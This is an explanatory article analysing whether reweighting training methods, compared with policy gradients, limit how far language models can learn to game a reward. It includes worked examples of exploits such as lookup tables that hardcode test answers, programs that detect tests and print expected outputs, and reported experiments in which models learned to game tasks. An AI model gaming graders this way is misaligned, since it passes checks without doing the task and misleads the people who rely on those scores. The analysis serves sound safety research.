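# Does reweighting a model's own samples limit how far it can game a reward?

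## What is being compared, and why might the training method matter?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then train it further to give useful answers. Much of this later training uses scores. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a program or a second model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score only stands in for what the developers want, so a model can learn to score well in ways they never intended. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Lambert's (2026) textbook on these methods, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as a persistent risk because the reward signal is "at best a proxy objective".

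Some training algorithms use the scores to select the model's better responses, then train the model to imitate them as it would imitate examples written by people. Others, the gradient-based methods of reinforcement learning, raise or lower the probability of each response according to its score, or follow the gradient of a learned score directly. Several researchers have argued or assumed that imitation is safer, because a model that only copies what it already produces is unlikely to discover a new way to cheat.

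### Policies, rewards and exploits

In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt *x*, the action is a whole response *y*, and the policy π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes *y* given *x*. The base policy is the model before the training under discussion, and it generates the first samples.

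Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns the *n*th prime number, and the grader runs the function on *n* = 1, 5 and 10. A program that searches for primes passes, and so does one that stores the answers 2, 11 and 29 in a table and returns nothing for any other *n*. The proxy reward, which is the score used in training, is 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing them, so both programs earn 1. The true reward, which would reflect what the designers want, is 0 for the table. The table is an exploit, meaning a response that earns the proxy reward although it fails the task. A program with an ordinary bug that the three tests miss is also an exploit, because the definition doesn't require intent.

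Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse this situation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, an automatic check such as a test suite supplies the reward. They sort responses into correct ones, errors the grader accepts and errors it rejects, and assume for simplicity that the grader never rejects a correct response. As an example with the same three classes, suppose the base policy answers the prime-number prompt with a correct program with probability 0.30, an exploit with probability 0.01, and a program that fails the tests with probability 0.69. These numbers are illustrative, and each class contains many different texts.

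The average proxy reward is then 0.31 and the average true reward is 0.30. The exploit share, the fraction of accepted responses that are exploits, is 0.01/0.31, or about 3.2%. Training on the proxy reward raises the 0.31, but the reward is the same for a correct program and an exploit, so either could account for the increase. A policy that wrote exploits 95% of the time and never wrote a correct program would score higher than one that wrote correct programs 90% of the time and exploits 1% of the time.

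### Reweighting methods

Most of the methods compared here use the advantage of a response, which is how much better it scores than the average response to the same prompt. In the example, an accepted program has an advantage of 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 and a rejected one has −0.31. The exploit and the correct program have the same advantage.

Reweighting methods fit the model to its own samples by maximum likelihood, as in supervised learning, and give each sample a nonnegative weight. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) developed a version for simulated robots and animated characters. A buffer stores the policy's actions, and the next policy maximizes the weighted sum of log π(*y* | *x*) over the stored actions. The weight is exp(*A*/β), where *A* is the advantage and β is a temperature set by the designer. With β = 0.25, an accepted program in the example gets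 a weight of about 15.8 and a rejected one about 0.29, so each accepted sample counts roughly 55 times as much.

Filtered fine-tuning weights samples more coarsely, giving a weight of one to those it keeps and zero to the rest. It is also commonly called rejection sampling, which Lambert describes as generating responses, scoring them with a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences), and fine-tuning on the best. *RAFT* (2023) repeats these steps, taking the highest-scoring of *K* responses each time.

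Expert iteration repeats this process, with each round sampling from the latest model. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes a simple version in which the model generates solutions to problems, a binary reward marks each one right or wrong, the model trains on the right ones, and the cycle repeats. According to the paper, this differs from standard reinforcement learning because all the samples within a round come from one frozen policy, whereas standard reinforcement learning keeps updating the policy and sampling from the newest version.

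### Policy gradients and value gradients

Policy-gradient methods also begin by sampling responses and scoring them. They then update the model's parameters along the gradient of each response's log-probability, multiplied by that response's advantage. When the advantage is negative, the update makes the response less likely. A failing program, which filtered fine-tuning would discard, gets a weight of −0.31. The two best-known versions for language models are PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). PPO usually estimates the average reward with a second network and limits how much one batch of samples can change the policy. GRPO takes the average from a group of responses to the same prompt.

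Much of the case for reweighting comes from a comparison with value-gradient methods. These learn a function *Q* that estimates how much reward will follow an action, differentiate *Q* with respect to the action, and change the action in the direction that increases *Q*. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) compares one such method with advantage-weighted regression. The value-gradient method's objective adds a penalty for straying from recorded behaviour to the learned value of the policy's own action.

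A driving log might contain steering angles between −10 and 10 degrees, while a learned *Q* keeps rising past 10 because no data contradict it. Advantage-weighted regression can only average over angles in the log, so it stays between −10 and 10. Park and colleagues describe such actions as lying within the convex hull of the data. The value-gradient method can "hillclimb" past 10 until the penalty stops it. Both designs are meant to keep a policy from exploiting errors in *Q*, but they differ in how much room they leave it to do so.

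### Support and KL divergence

The support of a policy is the set of responses to which it gives non-zero probability. If a policy can answer only "yes" or "no", its support is those two responses, and "maybe" lies outside it. For a language model, this strict definition excludes almost nothing. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the network's final step gives every token some positive probability, so every finite response that the generation rules permit has positive probability too.

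The useful notion is therefore effective support, which is the set of responses likely enough to appear in the samples actually drawn. It depends on how many samples are drawn as well as on the model. A response with probability *p* appears at least once in *n* independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 1% exploit in the prime-number example would appear in 8 samples about 8% of the time and in 100 samples about 63% of the time. An exploit with a probability of one in a million would appear in 100 samples only about 0.01% of the time.

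KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For a new policy π and an old policy π₀, it is the average of log(π/π₀) over responses drawn from π, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose training doubles the probability of each accepted class in the example, from 0.30 to 0.60 and from 0.01 to 0.02, which leaves 0.38 for failing programs. The divergence is 0.62 × log 2 + 0.38 × log(0.38/0.69), or about 0.20 nats. If the new policy gave any probability to a response that had zero probability under the old policy, the divergence would be infinite.

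### The hypothesis

The argument for reweighting is based on its objective, in which every term is a sampled response multiplied by a weight that is zero or positive. A response that was never sampled has no term, so the update does not train the model to produce it, however highly the grader would have scored it. The model therefore cannot learn an exploit by imitation if it never sampled that exploit. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) states formally that, in weighted fine-tuning on a stored set of samples, more passes over the data cannot create responses missing from it, and that even an ideal optimizer with the right weights could not recover them. The paper is concerned with missing good responses, but the same algebra applies to bad ones.

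*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* gives the fullest statement of the idea as a safety claim. It starts with an example from image generation: adjusting an image until a classifier is as sure as possible that it shows a cat produces a conglomeration of whiskers, ears and fur, while asking a model that has learned what pictures look like for one that people would caption "cat" produces an image that looks like a cat. The essay applies the same reasoning to agents that learn to reproduce recorded human behaviour and then act as if aiming for a high score. If the people in the recordings never knocked over a vase, breaking one is far from anything the agent has learned to do, even when the reward function would favour it. The essay makes the same argument about reward hacking. It adds that fine-tuning such an agent with policy gradients would make it more capable but "would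 probably ruin" this advantage.

The author also considers agents that go on to train on their own attempts, which is closer to expert iteration. The author expects the protection to weaken in that case, since after enough rounds a hack can look both normal and high-scoring, but still sees a benefit in the delay. A newly found hack would be rare at first and would spread over many rounds, giving people time to notice and intervene. The author calls these arguments suggestive sketches and proposes experiments to test them. The arguments also assume a human record free of the bad behaviour, whereas a language model's own samples may contain it.

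Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have relied on a narrower version of this idea for years, because an offline learner has a fixed log of past behaviour and cannot try anything new. A common approach learns value estimates, *Q*, from the log and then chooses the action with the highest estimate. The data keep these estimates roughly accurate for actions in the log, but estimates for other actions are extrapolations and are sometimes far too high. Choosing the maximum tends to select those overestimates. Here *Q* corresponds to the proxy reward, and the overrated, untested action corresponds to the exploit.

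Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, respond by never estimating the value of an action outside the log, and they use advantage-weighted imitation to obtain the final policy for the same reason. Peng and colleagues had already said that their method was less susceptible to problems from unfamiliar actions because it trains only on observed ones. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) goes further and says that such methods avoid these actions "completely". *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026) still relies on this assumption when it trains a robot this way, and cites as an advantage that the method stays tied to "the reliable data distribution".

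*RAFT* offers another reason to prefer filtering, unrelated to support. Because generation and training are separate steps, developers can read the filtered responses before the model learns from them and can catch flaws in the reward model. This benefit depends on how well the developers spot those flaws, and it would apply even if the samples were full of exploits.

In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that reweighting cannot teach a model an exploit outside its samples, so any exploit that spreads must start from behaviour the model already shows. This does not rule out the exploits in the prime-number example, which make up 1% of samples. A hundred samples will contain one on average, and filtering will keep it with the same weight as each of the thirty or so correct programs.

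### The main doubt

Policy gradient methods also learn only from sampled responses. PPO cannot compute an advantage for a program that nobody generated. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* builds on this fact to argue that, in PPO and similar algorithms, reward strengthens whatever led to it and does nothing for behaviour the agent never tried. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the highest-scoring policy assume far more exploration than any real agent does. The essay gives the example of a person who would find drugs on the other side of the world extremely rewarding. An idealized algorithm that propagates value through every possible state would make that person travel to get them, but someone who never takes the drugs never has the habit reinforced.

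Work on language models points the same way. Wu and colleagues ask whether RLVR extends what a model can do or mainly makes its existing successes more reliable. The "leash" in their title refers to the model's tie to its base model, though they observe some new successes. *SAGE* (2026) goes further, claiming that methods such as PPO and GRPO cannot move beyond what the base model can practically sample. If that is true of every response the reward accepts, it is true of exploits, and PPO and GRPO would share the limit that supposedly makes reweighting safer.

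The doubt also weakens the apparent support from offline reinforcement learning, where the danger comes from acting on estimated values for actions nobody took. Value-gradient methods are the clearest case. Peng and colleagues note that these methods are hard to apply when actions are discrete, because they must pass a gradient from the value function back through the action. Text is discrete, and for language models the practical alternative to reweighting is usually PPO or GRPO, which score responses the model wrote.

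Both families learn from samples, so that alone can't explain any difference in gaming between them. One possible cause is the negative weights, which move probability from failing responses to others, including some that never appeared in the batch. Another is the schedule, since a policy-gradient run may draw fresh samples at each of thousands of small updates, while expert iteration may stop after a few rounds.

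## Where does the support constraint come from, and what does one round guarantee?

Peng and colleagues derive the weighted objective of advantage-weighted regression from the more general problem of improving a policy as much as possible while keeping it close to the policy that generated the samples. The weights come from this derivation, and their size determines how far one round of training can raise the probability of an exploit.

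### From a KL limit to weighted imitation

For a single prompt, let π₀(*y*) be the probability the sampling policy assigns to response *y*, and let *A*(*y*) be the response's advantage. The aim is to find the policy π that maximizes the average advantage, Σ π(*y*) *A*(*y*), subject to its KL divergence from π₀ being at most ε nats. Without this limit, the solution would put all its probability on the response with the highest advantage, however rare it was under π₀.

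A robot's actions change the situations it meets, which complicates the problem. Peng and colleagues therefore evaluate the new policy in the situations the old one visited, which is accurate only while the two policies stay close. This problem doesn't arise for a language model that receives one score for a whole response, because its prompts don't depend on its answers.

The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the limit with a price of β for each nat of divergence. The quantity to maximize becomes

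Σ π(*y*) *A*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)),

with the probabilities still summing to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to π(*y*) must be the same for every response, since otherwise shifting a little probability from one response to another would improve the result. That derivative is *A*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) − β. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(*y*) gives the target policy

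π₁(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*A*(*y*)/β) / *Z*.

Here *Z* is the average of exp(*A*/β) over samples from π₀, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. A tighter KL limit corresponds to a larger β. *CAWR* (Hu, 2025) points out that the target approaches the sampling policy as β grows and concentrates on the action with the highest advantage as β shrinks. Peng and colleagues fix β by hand. In the prime-number example, β = 0.25 produces a target with 93.0% correct programs, 3.1% exploits and 3.9% failing programs, about 0.97 nats from the base policy.

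This target is only a list of probabilities, and the developers need a network that produces them. They choose the network π that minimizes the KL divergence Σ π₁(*y*) log(π₁(*y*)/π(*y*)). The network affects only the part −Σ π₁(*y*) log π(*y*), so minimizing the divergence means maximizing Σ π₁(*y*) log π(*y*). Substituting the formula for π₁ and dropping the constant *Z* leaves

Σ π₀(*y*) exp(*A*(*y*)/β) log π(*y*),

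which is the average, over samples from the old policy, of each sample's weight times its log-probability under the new one. Weighted imitation of the old samples therefore fits the target, even though nobody can sample from the target directly.

*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same derivation to language models. The method samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and fine-tunes the model on the weighted responses. It adds a second KL term to keep the model close to its original version. This term multiplies each weight by a power of the ratio of the original model's probability for the response to the current model's, so the weights remain non-negative.

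### Other choices of weight

The fitting step works for any non-negative weight *w*(*y*), because Σ *f*(*y*) log π(*y*) is always largest when π equals the distribution *f*. If *W* is the average weight over samples from π₀, an exact fit gives

π₁(*y*) = π₀(*y*) *w*(*y*) / *W*.

*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves this for reward-weighted regression, the older method from which Peng and colleagues developed theirs. Štrupl and colleagues use the reward itself as the weight, so an action that earns twice the average return doubles in probability. The proof assumes that rewards are positive and that the policy can assign any probabilities to actions.

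The guarantees below depend on the same freedom because they assume an exact fit to the full distribution of samples. Real training fits a network with shared parameters to a finite batch, and such a network can also raise the probability of responses that had zero weight.

Peng and colleagues describe reward-weighted regression with exponential weights, exp(reward/β). For a single prompt, this has the same target as the advantage-weighted version, because subtracting the prompt's average reward multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are divided by *W*. The subtraction still improved results considerably in their experiments, where one network had to fit many situations at once.

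When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, weighting by reward is the same as filtering. The target is the sampling policy restricted to accepted responses, and *W* is the acceptance rate. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, adopt this distribution as the ideal target for training with a verifier. Of all policies that produce only accepted responses, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base policy. They prove that the target under exponential weights converges to the same distribution as β approaches zero.

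Developers can also draw *n* responses to each prompt and fine-tune on the highest-scoring one, which is called distilling best-of-*n*. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta did this with Llama 2, and gives the exact distribution of the selected response when no two responses tie. If *F*(*y*) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than *y*, and *F*⁻(*y*) the probability that it scores strictly lower, then *y* is selected with probability *F*(*y*)ⁿ − *F*⁻(*y*)ⁿ. Dividing by π₀(*y*) gives the weight of *y*, which depends on how *y* ranks against other responses but not on how far apart their scores are.

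### Why support alone is a weak guarantee

The support constraint follows from the formula, because if π₀(*y*) = 0, then π₁(*y*) = 0 × *w*(*y*)/*W* = 0. A filter can therefore remove responses from the support but can't add any. Exponential weights are never zero, so they don't remove any either. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this an "equal-support update" in *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

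The proof requires non-negative weights. If a response had a negative weight, the objective would grow without limit as that response's probability fell towards zero, and the objective would not determine where the freed probability went.

A language model's support includes almost every text, so keeping it unchanged rules out very little. A method can preserve the support exactly and still make a rare exploit common. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) places several offline methods on one scale. At one end, the weight is exp(*A*/α)/π₀, where *A* is the advantage and α is the temperature. Dividing by π₀ cancels the sampling policy's probabilities, so a rare action with a high advantage becomes as likely as a common one.

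Suppose each class in the prime-number example consisted of a single program. With α = 0.25, this weighting would raise the exploit from 1% to 49.5% of responses, even though every response would still be in the original support. Correct programs would also make up 49.5%, and failures 0.9%. Weights that depend only on the reward prevent this, because they multiply the probability of every response with the same score by the same factor.

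### Probability caps

The exact fit multiplies the probability of *y* by *w*(*y*)/*W*, where *W* is the average weight, so no response's probability can grow by more than a factor of the largest weight divided by the average weight. A filter that accepts a share *a* of the samples has a largest weight of 1 and an average weight of *a*, so its cap is 1/*a*, and every accepted response reaches it.

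Best-of-*n* can select a response only if it appears among the *n* draws, which happens with probability at most *n* × π₀(*y*). It therefore raises a response's probability by at most a factor of *n*, with or without ties. A rare response that outranks everything else comes close to this cap. If a reward model scored the 1% exploit above every correct program, best-of-8 would select the exploit 7.7% of the time. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds a family of divergences between the best-of-*n* policy and the original. At one extreme of that family, the divergence is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, and its bound is log *n*, which matches the cap.

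The average weight can't be smaller than the smallest weight, so if advantages span a range *R*, exponential weights can multiply a sample's probability by at most exp(*R*/β). This cap is 54.6 for *R* = 1 and β = 0.25. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) identifies its exponential growth as a weakness of the KL-regularized target and replaces the KL penalty with the χ² divergence. The resulting weight is zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it, so the cap grows roughly as *R*/β. For *R* = 1 and β = 0.05, that is on the order of 20, compared with about 485 million for exponential weights.

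Clipping the weights also lowers the exponential cap. Peng and colleagues and He and colleagues both set a maximum weight, though they do so to prevent unstable gradients.

All of this applies to responses that receive one bounded score as a whole. An agent that acts repeatedly can accumulate reward without limit, and *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives an example with no cap on how much more likely an outcome can become. The agent repeatedly chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, initially with equal probability, and stops at a random time. With β = 1, the regularized optimum chooses the rewarded action about 73% of the time, making each such choice 1.46 times as likely as before. A run of 10 rewarded choices becomes about 45 times as likely, and a run of 50 about 180 million times. The paper does prove a weaker limit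 on such changes, since an outcome common under the new policy can't have been arbitrarily rare under the old one.

### The exploit share stays the same

The grader in the prime-number example accepts 31% of the base policy's programs. A pass/fail filter therefore multiplies the probability of each accepted program by 1/0.31, or about 3.2. Correct programs rise from 30% to 96.8% and exploits from 1% to 3.2%.

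| Training on the prime-number prompt | Probability cap | Correct | Exploits | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | – | 30.0% | 1.0% | 69.0% |
| Pass/fail filter | 1/*a* = 3.2 | 96.8% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Distilled best-of-8, ties broken at random | *n* = 8 | 91.8% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| Exponential weights, β = 0.25 | exp(*R*/β) = 54.6 | 93.0% | 3.1% | 3.9% |

The last two methods have higher caps, but they raise the exploit's probability slightly less than the filter does. The exploit shares its score with 31% of the samples, and no method can multiply that whole group's probability by more than 1/0.31, or about 3.2, because a probability can't exceed one.

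In every row, exploits make up 3.2% of accepted programs. They get the same weight as the other accepted programs, so their share doesn't change. A second exact round of filtering has no effect, because the policy now writes only accepted programs and they all get a weight of one. More rounds with exponential weights would remove the remaining failures, but exploits would still make up 3.2% of accepted programs.

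Maximizing the proxy reward doesn't guarantee this. A policy that writes only exploits also earns the full reward of 1, but it lies 4.6 nats from the base policy, compared with 1.2 nats for the filtered policy. Filtering produces the perfect-scoring policy that keeps accepted responses in their original proportions. Kruszewski and colleagues want this property because it preserves diversity. They train models to write mathematical proofs for Lean, a program that checks each step, and a hard theorem may have only a few rare proofs that the model can find. When the grader is less reliable than Lean, the same property also preserves rare exploits.

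The share stays constant only if the exploit and the correct answer score equally. Suppose a reward model gave the lookup table half a point more than a correct program. Exponential weighting with β = 0.25 would then give the lookup table e², or about 7.4, times as much weight, and the exploit share would rise from 3.2% to 19.8% in one round. The probability cap is the more general guarantee because it still applies in such cases.

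### Quantilizers and the bound on harm

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the same kind of cap to design safer agents. Her quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by proxy reward, and samples from the top fraction *q*. Each action in that fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely. A filter that accepts the top 31% of a model's samples is a quantilizer with *q* = 0.31.

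The cap leads directly to a bound on harm. Let *h*(*y*) ≥ 0 be the harm that action *y* causes, and let *k* be the average harm under the trusted distribution. If no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely, then

Σ π₁(*y*) *h*(*y*) ≤ Σ (π₀(*y*)/*q*) *h*(*y*) = *k*/*q*.

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's result, sampling from the top 10% can do at most 10 times as much harm as following the trusted distribution, and sampling from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. The bound holds even if no one knows which actions are harmful.

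If each lookup table in the prime-number example did 100 units of damage, the base policy would average 1 unit per response and the filtered policy 3.2, the most the bound allows. The guarantee is more valuable for a catastrophe that the base policy would cause once in a billion responses. After filtering, it would happen at most 3.2 times in a billion, even if the grader gave the response that caused it the highest score, whereas an agent that simply maximized the proxy might choose that response every time.

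Taylor also proved that quantilizing earns the most proxy reward of any strategy that makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely. The forum post *when to use quantilization* explains that the best such strategy raises the probability of the highest-scoring actions by the full factor until no probability remains for the others. A comment in the forum discussion *explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-*n* as a simpler method that is almost as good.

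*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out the conditions for the bound. Carey adds an unknown correction to the proxy reward to cover everything the designers care about but left out, and assumes that the correction's average under human demonstrations is at least −*k*. If the correction is never positive, meaning that the proxy never underrates an action, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its proxy reward minus *k*/*q*. If the correction can be arbitrarily large in both directions, the guarantee no longer holds, because large gains on some actions could offset large losses on others in the average, and a quantilizer might select the actions with losses. Carey also proves that a strategy that takes any action outside the demonstrations can perform arbitrarily badly, since the demonstrations provide no evidence about that action.

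Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed proxy rewards. The quantilizers imitated only the human demonstrations that the proxy ranked highest. One proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained on it with PPO leaned so far that it fell over. In a pinball game, a value-learning agent trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely. The quantilizers achieved better true performance than the reinforcement learning agents in all three tasks.

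Sampling from the top 1% clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations on the hopping task. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including on pinball, the only task that met the theorem's conditions. The experiment favours filtering over direct optimization, but the filtered data came from people playing the games, so it doesn't show that filtering a model's own samples would work as well.

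According to MIRI's announcement, quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions in the trusted distribution tend to have very high or very low value. Language models have a more basic problem, because the base policy takes the place of the trusted distribution. If that policy already games the grader often, *k* is large and the bound permits a great deal of harm.

### Prompts the model cannot solve

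The cap of 1/*a* is small when the grader accepts many responses and very large when it accepts few. For example, suppose the base policy never writes a correct program for a hard problem, but 0.1% of its attempts pass the tests by detecting them and printing the expected outputs. If the grader accepts only those attempts, the acceptance rate is 0.001, so the cap is 1,000, and an exact filter raises the share of exploits from 0.1% to 100%.

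The theorems all hold here. Exploits made up all the accepted responses before training and still do afterwards, so their share of accepted responses is unchanged. The harm bound also holds, but it allows harm to rise to 1,000 times its original level, which is the harm done if every response is an exploit.

Other weights limit the exploit more in a single round. Distilled best-of-8 raises it only to 0.8%, because it trains on a failing program whenever all eight draws fail. Exponential weights raise it to 5.2% with β = 0.25, but to 95.7% with β = 0.1. He and colleagues also divide advantages by their standard deviation across a batch before exponentiating. In a batch containing only such problems, this would widen the range of advantages from 1 to about 32, so in practice only their maximum weight would limit the exploit.

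A few unsolvable prompts can also dominate the overall exploit rate. Suppose 90% of training prompts resemble the prime-number example and 10% resemble this one. Under the base policy, exploits account for 0.9% of all responses and 3.3% of accepted ones. After an exact filter on each prompt, the model writes only accepted responses, and 12.9% of them are exploits. The exploit share of accepted responses hasn't changed on any individual prompt. The overall share rises because the unsolvable prompts now contribute a tenth of all accepted responses, up from almost none.

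## Does the limit survive many samples and repeated rounds?

The one-round guarantees limit how much training can multiply an exploit's probability. They offer little protection if the samples contain the exploit anyway, or if developers apply the multiplication repeatedly. Both depend on how many samples developers draw, how they draw them, and how many rounds they run.

### How rare must an exploit be to stay out of the samples?

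The softmax that turns a language model's scores into token probabilities never produces an exact zero, so a rare exploit stays out of the training data only because nobody draws enough samples to find it.

An exploit with probability *p* per sample has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ chance of appearing at least once, where *N* is the number of samples in the whole run. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) gives a realistic *N*. It trained a small open model on counting problems, and in the runs that matched GRPO and filtered fine-tuning on sampling, each method got 19,200 responses.

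| Probability per sample | Expected appearances in 19,200 samples | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 19 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.9 | 85% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.19 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.019 | 2% |

These figures are for an exploit that works on every prompt, such as a phrase that misleads the grader. Chaudhry's filtered fine-tuning experiments drew 192 responses to each of 100 prompts. If an exploit works on only one of those prompts, and each response to that prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it, the chance that it appears at all is about 2%. Finite sampling is therefore much more likely to miss an exploit specific to one prompt than a general weakness in the grader.

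Finding no exploits in samples from the base policy before training is weak evidence that none will appear during training. Wu and colleagues give a bound for correct solutions that applies equally to exploits. After *n* samples without a success, the 95% upper limit on the success probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. Zero exploits in 8,192 samples is therefore compatible with a rate of 1 in 2,700, and at that rate a training run of 19,200 samples would contain about seven exploits.

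Recent work defines effective support precisely using a threshold ε. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MInTRL*, define the ε-support of a policy as the set of correct responses with probability above ε. They count a response as correct if the verifier gives it a reward of 1, so with an imperfect verifier the set would include exploits. Wu and colleagues instead apply the threshold to the total probability of all responses to a question that pass the verifier.

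For exploits, the summed probability of all versions is more useful than the probability of one version, because any one long text is improbable. If a model gives each token of a 200-token program a probability of 0.95, the exact program has a probability of about 1 in 28,000, even if the model writes some version of it almost every time. A probability threshold on single texts could therefore exclude every version of an exploit that the model uses constantly.

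An exploit may need to appear more than once to spread. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained very small models on text puzzles with GRPO. A run had a 50% chance of learning a rare winning action when the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success with that action was about 35. With a larger budget, models could learn some actions that had seemed undiscoverable. The threshold changed with the learning rate and model size, so 35 does not apply generally.

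In filtered fine-tuning, the effect of a single sampled exploit depends on what else passes the filter. On Chaudhry's mixed-difficulty prompts, the filter kept 7,961 responses, so one exploit among them would carry little weight. But only 595 of those responses came from the 34 hard prompts, and five prompts had no correct response. An exploit on one of those five would be the model's only training example for that prompt.

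### Support depends on how the samples are drawn

Sampling settings alone can change the effective support. Wu and colleagues define accessibility under a stated decoding protocol, with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-*p* value of 0.95. A temperature below 1 favours tokens that are already likely, while top-*p* keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. If an exploit requires a token with a probability of 1%, and the only alternative has 99%, a temperature of 0.6 lowers the rare token's probability to about 0.05%, and top-*p* then removes it. The softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so these zeros come only from truncation and disappear when someone changes the setting.

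Other changes to the procedure make rare exploits easier to find. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI models on tasks that gave a high score only for gaming the instructions. On one of the harder tasks, gpt-4o-mini found no exploit in 10,240 separate attempts. The researchers then let it make several attempts in one conversation, where it could see its earlier attempts. After each failure, it received its score and a request to reflect on how to improve. It found the exploit in 2% of these conversations, with no change to its weights.

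Extra attempts alone can't explain the difference. By the 3/*n* rule, zero successes in 10,240 attempts implies a single-attempt success rate below about 1 in 3,400. Success in 2% of conversations implies a higher rate, about 1 in 500 attempts, even if every conversation ran to ten attempts. More capable models gained more from reflection, and the best succeeded in 97% of conversations, up from just above zero.

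McKee-Reid and colleagues also compared the two sampling procedures inside expert iteration, giving each the same budget of output tokens. The model worked through a series of increasingly serious tasks, and they fine-tuned it on its successful attempts at each task before moving to the next. They ended a run if a task produced fewer than ten successes.

With single attempts, two of the three runs stopped early, at the third task, because they had too few successful samples. Effective support was therefore a barrier at this budget, but an unreliable one, because the third run differed only in its random seed and collected 19 successes on that task and 342 on the next. With reflection, the three runs collected 12, 45 and 5 successes on the third task, so two continued and one stopped.

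The reflection runs trained the model only on the attempt that passed, and the researchers then tested it without reflection. In two of the three runs, the model occasionally gamed a final task it had never trained on. No model trained on single attempts gamed that task. The experiment used only one model and three runs per method. It also excluded honest successes by design, though in ordinary training they would usually outnumber the exploits.

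The one-round formula shows why reflection gets around the limit. Let μ(*y*) be the probability of response *y* under the procedure that produces the samples, with all its hints, retries and corrections, and let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the base policy gives it from the bare prompt. If *w* is the weight and *W* its average over the samples, an exact fit gives π₁(*y*) = μ(*y*) *w*(*y*)/*W*, so that

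π₁(*y*)/π₀(*y*) = (μ(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) × (*w*(*y*)/*W*).

The probability cap limits only the second factor. The first can be very large, because a response that is nearly impossible from the prompt alone may be common after three rounds of feedback.

Chen and colleagues bound the first factor when a second model corrects partly written responses. The second model replaces a mistaken step with a short correction, and the policy then continues from there. If the policy always gives the best next token a probability of at least ν, then *N* corrected tokens can reach responses up to (1/ν)ᴺ times rarer than ordinary sampling would. With ν = 0.01, two corrected tokens allow a factor of up to 10,000. The method is meant to find correct solutions, but the same calculation would apply to corrections that steered a response towards an exploit.

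### Caps multiply

In expert iteration, each round's cap applies to a probability that earlier rounds have already raised. *BOND* (2024) builds a training method on the simplest case, repeated best-of-*N*. Drawing *N* responses from a best-of-*N* policy and keeping the best gives the same distribution as best-of-*N*² from the original policy, so *M* rounds are equivalent to best-of-*N*ᴹ. For best-of-5, the cap is 5 after one round and 5⁹, or about 1.95 million, after nine.

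Suppose an exploit starts at one in a million responses and the reward model ranks it above every other response. If each round fits its target exactly, the exploit makes up 0.3% of responses after five rounds, 1.6% after six, 7.5% after seven, 32% after eight and 86% after nine. Quantilizers lose their protection in the same way. If developers keep the top 10% of responses in each round and recalculate the cutoff every time, six rounds select the top millionth of the original distribution. The bound on harm rises from 10 times the original level after one round to a million times that level after six.

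Finite samples can delay this growth or skip most of it. With 19,200 draws a round, a one-in-a-million exploit has a 2% chance of appearing in the first round. If its probability stays the same until it appears, it has a 16% chance of appearing within nine rounds, so most nine-round runs would never reinforce it.

A run that draws the exploit can exceed the cap. Best-of-5 reduces 19,200 draws to 3,840 training examples, so a single exploit among them has about 260 times its original share. If the model reproduced that proportion, the next 19,200 draws would contain five exploits on average, and at least one in over 99% of runs. The cap of 5 still holds on average across all runs, because only the 2% that draw the exploit exceed the cap and the rest see no increase.

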